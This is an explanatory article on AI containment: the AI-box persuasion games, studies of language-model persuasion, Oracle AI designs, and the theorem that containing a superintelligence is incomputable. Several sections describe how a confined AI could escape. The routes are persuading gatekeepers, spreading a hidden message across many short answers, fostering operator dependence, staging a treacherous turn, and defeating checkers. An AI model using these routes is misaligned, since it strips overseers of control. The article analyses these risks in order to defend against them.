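| Corwin | 26 | No time limit; he approached the gatekeepers | Many | Some |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | Gatekeepers paid to play the last two | 1 | 3 |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | Tuxedage as gatekeeper | 0 | 1 |
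| Author of *I played as AI in AI box* | 1 | Anonymous gatekeeper | 0 | 1 |
| AI player in the 2022 account | 1 | Known from its title | 0 | 1 |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | No money at stake | 1 | 0 |

Excluding Corwin's, five of the thirteen games ended in a release. This is not an estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, because nobody knows how many games went unreported. Three commenters on Datawitch's account said they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether winning gatekeepers usually bother to write it up.

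### From a human player to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky's original aim was fairly narrow. On the mailing list where he announced the games, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he wanted to refute people who concluded that no argument could move them because they could not imagine one. A single release is enough to show that this is a bad way to reason. Alexei, one of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, said afterwards that he had made this mistake.

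People usually conclude from the experiment that if a human can sometimes talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing the AI, a superintelligence, which would be more persuasive than any human, should succeed more often. An AI that can exchange text with people is therefore already exposed to the world, however secure its hardware is. This argument also assumes that a real gatekeeper would not be much harder to persuade than the people who played the game.

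Datawitch adds that a real gatekeeper would face the AI in eight-hour shifts, every day. The AI would need to succeed on only one of those days. If a gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving in on any one day, and the days were independent, the chance of at least one release over 250 working days would be about 92%. The days probably would not be independent, because someone who has refused a hundred times is likely to be unusually stubborn, so the true figure would be lower.

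Few companies now keep an AI in anything like this box. Datawitch points out that OpenAI and Google connected their chatbots to the internet within months of launching them. A commenter replied that the game still matters, because people at these companies read what a new model writes and decide whether to approve its release. The commenter thought these gatekeepers were too confident that they could avoid being fooled.

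### How much the games can prove

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The most obvious problem is that he and most later players have kept their transcripts secret. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that he did so because readers would look at the winning argument and decide it would not have worked on them. This is reasonable up to a point, since an AI player facing a different gatekeeper would have had a different conversation. One of the two players in Datawitch's game also defended the secrecy rule, because they had said many things during the game that they would not want posted on LessWrong.

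Secrecy makes it impossible to rule out more ordinary explanations. A gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or might have given in so that people would take the danger of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone. One of Datawitch's commenters proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer only a few questions like these. Tuxedage had already done something similar. A reader confirmed that the SoundLogic game followed the rules, and Alexei checked the log of the game against the anonymous gatekeeper. It therefore seems unlikely that those two games were made up, but outsiders still cannot judge whether the winning arguments would have worked on a professional.

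The players were also unusual. Yudkowsky would play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine giving in, which makes his early wins more impressive. But they belonged to a small community that takes speculative arguments about AI very seriously. A commenter on Tuxedage's games suspected that this made them easier to persuade than the general public, or even than most AI researchers. Corwin's series avoids part of this problem because he approached his gatekeepers instead of waiting for volunteers, though he still chose whom to approach.

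It may matter more that the gatekeepers knew that nothing would happen if they gave in. In 2002 Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, suggested addressing this by having other people question gatekeepers in public before a game, to show how committed they were. Money is a more direct test. Yudkowsky won both of his games for trivial sums but only one of three for thousands of dollars, as one would expect if higher stakes make gatekeepers resist harder. But five games are very few, and Yudkowsky thought that, unlike the earlier gatekeepers, the people who offered him thousands were merely curious, not sincerely convinced that a superintelligence would fail to persuade them.

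One person who read Datawitch's account offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human playing the AI could persuade them to release it, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player would break even with a one in eleven chance of winning. Real stakes would not all favour keeping the AI confined, though, because a company with a confined superintelligence would have strong commercial reasons to let it out, and perhaps medical ones.

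The AI side's losses show that human players cannot win reliably, even when they expect to. Before his last two games, Tuxedage put his chances at 90% and 85%, while his opponents put them at 2% and less than 1%. Both opponents said afterwards that he had come close. He wondered whether they were only justifying the money they had spent, and whether his one victory had been luck. The anonymous gatekeeper had prepared by reading Tuxedage's earlier accounts, which suggests that training may help gatekeepers.

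The larger conclusion still holds despite these losses, because it requires only that a human playing the AI sometimes succeeds. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, decided after some thought that this had been the wrong choice. A gatekeeper who released a real superintelligence might decide the same thing too late to act.

### How persuasive today's systems are

Researchers can now measure how persuasive real AI systems are, in public and with thousands of subjects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The comparison with skilled humans is more relevant to the AI-box argument, because an advertisement cannot respond to what a person says.

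Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

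The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The systems also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

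Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The average number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked how far opinions moved.

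The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

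Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when an AI tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

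| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the persuasive text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even for people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

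The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game is like someone having the open conversation. The two players discuss release, and the rules forbid the gatekeeper from walking away. The covert result is more relevant to employees who use a confined system for other work. It is mildly reassuring about them, but the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it to persuade.

### From a changed opinion to a gatekeeper's decision

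The results of Hackenburg and colleagues strongly support one premise of the AI-box argument. Existing systems already persuade people by text better than some of the most skilled humans do, so it would be strange if a superintelligence were worse.

These results provide much less evidence about how a trained gatekeeper would behave. The participants had not promised to hold a particular view or been warned to resist persuasion, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. Even their donations came only from a £1 bonus. A gatekeeper would be under instructions and might lose a job, or much more, by disobeying them. A shift of average size can also be too small to change a decision. If a gatekeeper's willingness to release an AI rose 14 points, from 5 to 19 on a scale of 100, the gatekeeper would presumably still refuse.

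But some people moved much further than the average. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How much they thought a partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was inaccurate. This would be a serious weakness in a gatekeeper who relied on the AI for facts. The persuasive effects faded over months, but that would not help if the gatekeeper could release the system in a moment.

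This seems enough to justify treating a text channel as a security risk, but it does not establish that conversation alone would free a superintelligence from a well-run laboratory. Nobody has reported a trial in which a current AI, rather than a human pretending to be one, tried to persuade trained gatekeepers with a lot to lose to release it.

Laboratories can also make the gatekeeper's job easier than it is in the game. The slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater, so limiting the length and speed of its replies reduced the danger but did not remove it. Designers of question-answering systems have proposed much tighter limits on the length and form of answers. A laboratory could also ensure that the people who talk to the AI cannot release it. This would help less if those who can release it relied on what their colleagues told them, because the AI could then persuade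 them indirectly.

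## The Oracle AI proposal for a confined question-answerer

An Oracle AI is a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It may know as much as any general AI system, but it can do very little. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* because giving a superintelligence reliably good goals had turned out to be considerably harder than expected. Even if nobody can be sure of such a system's goals, people might still get something useful from it by tightly restricting what it can do.

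*Thinking inside the box: controlling and using an Oracle AI* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An earlier paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, had called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. "Might be safer" seems more accurate, because people who trust an oracle for being confined may check its answers less carefully.

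### What the restrictions prevent and what they leave open

A physically isolated computer has no connection to other machines and controls no equipment, so the AI cannot copy itself elsewhere, break into other systems or build anything. But somebody still has to read its answers, which leaves one channel to the outside open.

Limiting the AI to short answers narrows that channel, because a single word, unlike a long reply, can't contain a persuasive argument or a program that does more than it appears to do. But the AI can still choose whichever permitted answer suits it, and it could spread a longer message across many answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, so a thousand of them could spell out about 125 characters of ordinary text, and a million roughly 20,000 words.

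Operators can make it harder for the AI to spread a message across several answers by restoring it to an earlier saved state after each one. The AI then cannot befriend anyone over several weeks or learn which arguments worked. But the operators still remember its earlier answers and have already acted on them. A later question may also reveal an earlier answer. If somebody asks how to manufacture a particular drug, the AI can guess that an earlier copy recommended it and, if it has the same goals, might continue that copy's plan.

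Armstrong and colleagues would also restrict questions to those whose answers operators can check before relying on them, or can act on in ways they can later reverse. This suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, such as factoring a large number. But people find only the faults they look for, and a drug could cure a disease as promised yet have an effect twenty years later that no trial would detect. It is also hard to judge in advance what can be reversed. Some actions, such as buying a share, are easy to undo, but knowledge of a weapon design can't be taken back. Many of the questions people would most like to ask, such as how to run an economy, have answers that they can neither check beforehand nor easily reverse after acting on them.

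### Why the operators are the weak point

Armstrong and colleagues regard physical isolation as the easy part. Organisations already know how to guard a room and keep a computer off a network, and a machine cannot use a cable that isn't there, however intelligent it is. The operators are harder to secure because an oracle is useless unless somebody reads its answers and acts on them.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists three ways this could go wrong: traps, social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security rules) and dependence. Dependence can develop even if the AI isn't hostile. Operators who have received five hundred good answers will probably check the next one less carefully, and an organisation that has built its plans around the oracle will be reluctant to switch it off. The role-played releases described earlier involved only a few hours of conversation,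 too little time for dependence to develop.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, have less confidence in technical barriers but are slightly more hopeful about the people who work with the AI. They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing tool they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. A laboratory that relies on such software to keep the AI away from its monitoring tools is therefore at risk even if it has disconnected the computer from the network. Very few people need to deal with the AI directly, so the laboratory can screen and train them carefully, though they might still face "extremely clever trickery". The AI might also get a message to somebody outside the group, who could help it by doing something as innocent as plugging in a device.

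### Other designs for the box

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter kind of box, which he called the leakproof singularity ("singularity" here means the intelligence explosion that Good had described). People would let AI systems develop inside a simulated world and study them from outside. Chalmers thought a perfectly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because observing the simulation lets information out. He also wanted to stop information from getting in, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out what would persuade an observer to release it. Even the design of the simulated world might give it clues about the designers.

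An oracle under this rule could say little about medicine or economics, because it would need to know about the world to answer questions about it. Chalmers expected that a superintelligence would escape his box if it wanted to. He thought the box could still help with earlier systems, which their creators could watch for a time before lowering the barriers one by one. He added that if the systems were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, though people could slow that world down. A similar worry might apply to resetting a conscious oracle after every answer.

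In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a security protocol. Simple programs with no power to release the AI would handle all contact with it. People would ask it only "safe questions", which a human could eventually answer without help. For example, a scientist might have two equally promising cancer treatments, only one of which works, and each might take three years to develop and test. Picking at random, the scientist would find the cure in 4.5 years on average, or in three if a truthful oracle said which to try first. If the oracle lied, the scientist would lose three years, which could also have happened by chance.

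This reassurance weakens as the AI answers more questions. A hostile AI that answered twenty such questions could choose one of about a million sequences of answers, and chance would almost never produce that sequence. Yampolskiy wanted a group of experts to review each question, but they would have to foresee the combined effect of all the answers. It is also hard to think of many valuable questions with such evenly matched options.

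Chalmers and Yampolskiy were mainly concerned with superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues also wrote for developers who might reach human-level AI without expecting to, and who would refuse to work under very restrictive rules. They describe a medium level of containment, between light and heavy, that adds only a modest burden. It might include specialised hardware, outside supervisors who run drills, and a rule that the AI keeps no information about its researchers from one run to the next. They would combine different types of tools, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the rest, and put alarms in the outer layers to report a breach of the inner ones.

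The Oracle AI proposal also faces Chalmers's problem with information. Developers would like to keep books on psychology and computer security away from an AI that might use them to escape. But one promising way to make an AI safe is to have it learn what people value, which would require it to learn about people.

### Several barriers and few uses

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) based a model of containment on nuclear power stations. Reactor operators want a steady chain reaction and rely on several barriers in case it starts to run away. The design makes a runaway reaction difficult, detectors trigger emergency rods, further systems limit the damage if the rods fail, and a concrete building holds in the radioactivity.

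Turchin proposes four levels of defence for AI. The first is a design that fails harmlessly and has little ability to improve itself. The second is monitoring for a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI starts working against its owners. Turchin hopes to catch the AI after it forms this intention but before it hides it, an interval that might last only a millisecond. The third level is isolation, and the fourth is a set of ways to stop an AI that has escaped. He thinks developers who need the isolation have most likely failed already, though it might still give them about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI.

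If barriers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Four barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in 10,000. Even unreliable barriers help if there are enough of them. Turchin counts about thirty measures, and if each failed 90% of the time, the chance that all of them failed would be about 4%.

Turchin also reports Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities like this. An AI able to defeat one barrier may well be able to defeat the next, or find a route around all of them. In the extreme case, four barriers that each fail one time in ten would always fail together, so the risk would be one in ten instead of the one in ten thousand that multiplication gives. Nuclear accidents have also involved connected failures. At Fukushima, Turchin notes, the spent fuel pools were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown also affected them.

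The other half of the model is to use the full system rarely. Risk builds up over independent uses just as it does over independent holders, so if each use has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of none in *n* uses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Turchin's example is an oracle that answers 1,000 questions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error. The chance that it answers all of them without such an error is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. On this view, developers don't need perfect safety if they need only a limited number of answers.

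Broad release would use up such a budget almost at once. If a million people each asked one question, the same rate would produce 100 disasters on average, and the chance of none would be about 4 in 10^44. To keep a 90% chance of no disaster, the developers would have to make each question a thousand times less likely to cause one.

| Number of uses | Chance of no disaster at 1 in 10,000 per use | Chance of no disaster at 1 in 10 million per use |
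|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 90% |

It would be very hard to establish that an oracle was this safe. Developers would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster, thirty times as many as Turchin had in mind, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. They could test weaker systems instead, but would then have to assume that the results applied to the oracle too. Babcock and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that it might take unsafe tests to find out whether testing is safe.

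### Whether each use is a separate risk

The formula treats each question as an independent risk. That is roughly right for random mistakes but not for a fixed property of the system, such as its goals. The total risk from a fixed property cannot exceed the chance that the system has it, as with a flaw that every holder's copy shares. If there is a 10% chance that an oracle is hostile, and a hostile one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster at each use, the chance of no disaster is about 94% after 1,000 uses and 90% after a million. Rationing the questions achieves little here, and the developers would do better to find out whether the system is hostile.

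Other connections between uses raise the risk above the formula's estimate. A hostile oracle could give good answers until somebody asks a question that gives it a real chance to escape. Unlike trained operators, some members of the public would deliberately search for a question that defeats the safeguards, and once one of them published it, thousands of others could ask it too.

Turchin varies the rate with the system's intelligence. He supposes that people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without endangering the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. (He concedes that IQ doesn't really extend that far.) He hopes that an AI somewhere between them, perhaps equal to ten people working together, would be both useful and controllable. He calls that number an intuitive bet. It matters a great deal because limiting the number of uses is unnecessary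 well below the dangerous level and doesn't help well above it.

### Too restricted to be useful

Every restriction on an oracle gives people less reason to build it. Turchin himself writes that "AI without internet access will be useless", and suggests giving it an old copy of the internet instead. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers in a race would reject heavy containment, because anyone who adopted it would fall behind. Inconvenience can also make a container less secure, since researchers may break something important to get around a limitation or ignore an alarm after too many false ones.

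One reply is that a few answers could be worth a great deal. Turchin points out that solving a problem such as ageing might take far fewer than a billion answers. If an oracle cost a billion dollars to build, a thousand answers would have to be worth a million dollars each to cover that cost. A government or a medical charity might have a thousand such questions, but a company that sells subscriptions could not operate this way.

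Turchin would limit how often people need the oracle by having it write a narrow program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs. People could then run that program as often as they liked. But a program is a long answer that is hard to check, so this approach gives up the protection of short answers.

Babcock and colleagues give a better reply, that containment is for testing. They agree that it cannot keep people safe in the long term, but want developers to use it while working on systems that would not need it, such as an AI that lets its creators find and fix its faults. A container for testing doesn't have to earn money, but it does have to let researchers learn enough before a competitor releases a system, which is still demanding.

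### One project's box

Containment protects people only from the system inside it. Turchin calls it a local solution and admits that it could favour less careful projects, because a confined AI cannot stop anyone else's AI from taking over. Yudkowsky's argument raises the same problem of rivals. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist. It also describes an oracle as a powerful resource, so people may compete for access even if the oracle works perfectly.

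Turchin argues that containment needs some form of global enforcement, such as a ban on uncontained systems or an "AI police". Without that, an oracle might still help if its owners used their thousand questions to work out how to align more capable systems. They would have to do this before their rivals caught up, and they would have to be able to recognise a correct solution.

Several contained systems could also check one another, so an oracle that gave a false answer would risk disagreeing with the others. But *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which proposes keeping many superintelligences in separate boxes, concedes that at least one escape is more likely with many systems than with one. It also leaves the design of the physical boxes to others.

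### Harm that travels in the answers

Even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers, because people ask questions in order to act on the answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, that the oracle knows which one, and that it values release above anything else. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer, and they describe two designs that they think would avoid this.

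The counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the answer, waits to see what happens in the world and scores the oracle's accuracy. On every other occasion the oracle gets nothing, and the operators shut it down before they look at what it wrote. If the question is about a number *F* and the oracle answers *o*, the score could be

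−(*F* − *o*)²

The oracle's expected score is highest when *o* is its honest estimate of *F*'s expected value. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is always zero whenever someone reads its answer.

Such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast became public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's errors fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

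The design accepts this inaccuracy in exchange for safety. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would partly decide the outcomes it is supposed to predict. For the same company, it would do better to forecast 10.5, because the forecast would push the profit up to exactly 10.5.

The counterfactual design suits only some questions. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment on the occasions when the oracle's answer stays hidden, or the answer can't be scored. When an answer is hidden, people must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and base its answer on what people would do after reading the second one's. The design also fails if the oracle can tamper with the scoring.

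The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that people consider safe. Suppose they trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but the combined answer might be unsafe even though each half is on the safe list. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, an oracle must optimize only for the reward for its next answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers. Turchin's formula leaves out this risk because it treats each answer as a separate event.

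Both designs protect against an oracle that manipulates people in order to escape, but they do much less about one that stays in its box and gives harmful advice. Turchin borrows an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste to lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. An AI could also sincerely advise generals that a nuclear first strike was worth the risk. People could also misuse the oracle, so its owners would still have to screen users.

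Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid giving the AI a motive to manipulate people. They observe that work on oracles has traditionally tried to contain a superintelligence that already exists, and propose training one that is unlikely to develop preferences. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. The data would record most texts as claims that somebody made. If a text expressed a wish to survive, for example, the system would treat the wish as a fact about the text's author, which would make the system less likely to imitate it. Training would never reward a prediction for what happened after people read it. A separate check would withhold any answer that seemed much more likely to cause harm than giving no answer would be.

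Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would favour that rare pattern. The assumptions are demanding. One step has to separate claims from facts, and Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve without providing an algorithm. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or what happens if somebody builds the predictor into an agent.

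### The connected agents of 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that even a chatbot is an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, although its only actions are pieces of text. On this view, an oracle differs from other agents mainly in how little it can do at once. The paper also says that economic pressure to reduce human oversight is strong, and expects the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents.

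The agents that companies sell in 2026 have almost none of the restrictions in the Oracle AI design. They search the internet, run programs and operate other people's software. Their output can be a whole computer program, and many agents keep notes from one session to the next. They often act before anyone has checked their reasoning, and some of their actions, such as sending a message, are impossible to undo. Companies offer them to the general public rather than to a few trained operators.

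The number of uses has also grown, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task, and each step is a separate opportunity for error. At 200 steps per task, Turchin's budget of 1,000 uses would last for five tasks.

Turchin's 1 in 10,000 figure was for an oracle far more capable than today's agents, so it doesn't imply that they are as dangerous. He thought people could safely run weak systems a billion times. Companies that release connected agents are in effect betting that their models are still too weak for a limit on runs to matter. If a later model were strong enough for it to matter, a company could go back to something like an oracle, with a few people questioning a disconnected machine, but that model could no longer do most of the work that customers pay agents to do.

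## The 2021 theorem that containing a superintelligence is incomputable

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in January 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and four other computer scientists proved that part of the containment problem has no solution, because no program can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. They concluded that total containment is impossible in principle, although designers of confined systems usually treat it as an engineering problem that better barriers might solve.

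They had posted a preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* in 2016. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them by 2021, announced the published version in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is sound, but it supports a much narrower claim than the press release's title.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of telling, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Waiting can only confirm that a program stops, because one that is still running after a year might stop a minute later. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every case. If a perfect predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops"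 and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no perfect predictor can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

### How a perfect harm detector would solve it

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a function called Harm(*R*, *D*). It takes a program *R* and some data *D*, and determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. For a superintelligence, *D* would be the state of the world. Harm must always finish, and it must always be right. The proof that no such function exists has five steps:

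1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that begins by running *T* on *I* in isolation, so that this part cannot hurt anyone.
3. Add an instruction to harm people, which the computer reaches only after *T* has stopped.
4. HaltHarm now harms people if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, it never gets as far as the harm.
5. Give HaltHarm's code to Harm, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.

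The Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The definition of harm matters little, as long as the program has at least one way of causing it.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which the forbidden act is "opening the safe". A program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows of such a number below 4 × 10^18. Goldbach's conjecture is that none exists, but it was still unproved in November 2026. Until somebody proves it, nobody can certify this short, readable program as safe.

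### What the paper means by containment

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They write this strategy as a function, Control(*R*, *D*), which calls Harm and then either blocks the program or runs it. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so it follows from the theorem that no single algorithm solves the containment problem in every case.

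The theorem depends heavily on the requirement to let the machine act when it would do no harm. A laboratory that never switched its machine on would prevent all harm, but it would not meet the theorem's definition of containment. Containment in the usual sense, such as physical isolation, doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues begin by supposing that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly, and ask whether experts could then verify that it was safe to let out. Their theorem shows that no procedure for screening systems by reading their code will always separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones. It leaves open whether a superintelligence would escape containment.

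### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper also claims that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. This relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which Alfonseca and colleagues summarise as meaning that every non-trivial property of a program is undecidable. (A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.)

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not to every non-trivial property. For example, whether a program has exactly ten internal states is a non-trivial property, but it can be settled by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence may also fall outside the theorem, because it plausibly depends on speed. If ChatGPT had needed a year for each reply, people would probably have thought it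 less intelligent, even if its replies were the same. Fox therefore considers the 2021 paper's conclusion about recognising intelligence unproved, though not necessarily false.

Fox makes a similar point about containment, noting that a program might briefly write a secret into memory, where an observer could read it, without outputting it. This doesn't affect the harm theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues prove from the halting problem without using Rice's theorem. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, and cites Yudkowsky's role-played escapes as a reason. But those games are evidence of how easily people give in, which has little to do with computability.

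### One program and every program

The main objection came within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

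Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, so they assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving real problems doesn't seem to require it. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. CSER adds that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

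The theorem also doesn't identify any program whose safety is forever unknowable. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that a particular checker would accept, and causes harm if it finds one. A checker that never approves a dangerous program can't approve this one, so the program never causes harm and is therefore safe. Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and add the program to a list of approved programs. The checker combined with this list will then fail on some other program.

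### Checkers that may refuse

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods are possible, and say that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But all the errors could be refusals to run safe programs, which would be inconvenient rather than catastrophic.

Pérez-Acle states what such a cautious checker has to do. Let *P* be all the safe programs, *O* the ones that the checker is obliged to approve, and *A* the ones that it does approve. It works if

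*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

so that it approves everything it must and nothing dangerous. The harm theorem rules out only the case where *A* equals *P*. Pérez-Acle tried cautious methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. They certified 98.2% as safe and were never wrong. These are tiny programs, though, and a crude rule such as "no forbidden instruction anywhere" rejects a growing share of safe systems as the systems get larger.

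Each of the following methods, all in use, avoids the theorem by giving something up:

| Method | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The Linux kernel's extension verifier (eBPF) | Admits only programs it can prove safe | Rejects some safe programs |
| Proof-carrying code | Each program arrives with a proof that a machine can check | Rejects safe programs that have no proof |
| Ethereum's "gas" limit | Caps how long each transaction may compute | Covers only what happens before the cap |
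| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden act when a program attempts it | Gives no verdict in advance, and somebody must specify the act |
| Learned classifier | Predicts quickly whether code is safe | Gets some programs wrong or gives no answer |

### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, but every real computer's memory is limited. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it runs a fixed program with no further input, it must halt or repeat a state within 2^*m* steps, and once it repeats a state, it loops forever. A checker could therefore determine whether the program halts by watching it for 2^*m* steps.

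This is little help in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A time limit makes the problem easier, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must work for nearly as long as the limit allows. These programs again consult the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. In one simulation, he wrote such a program against each of eight checkers. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right, and the other seven failed at every time limit he tried.

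This is a modest argument for sandboxes. If a perfect check can take as long as running the program, a laboratory might as well run the program behind a barrier that blocks the forbidden act.

Ordinary programs can usually be checked for safety. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. But a misaligned superintelligence might write programs specifically to defeat its checkers, so results from random programs are weak evidence about the programs it would write.

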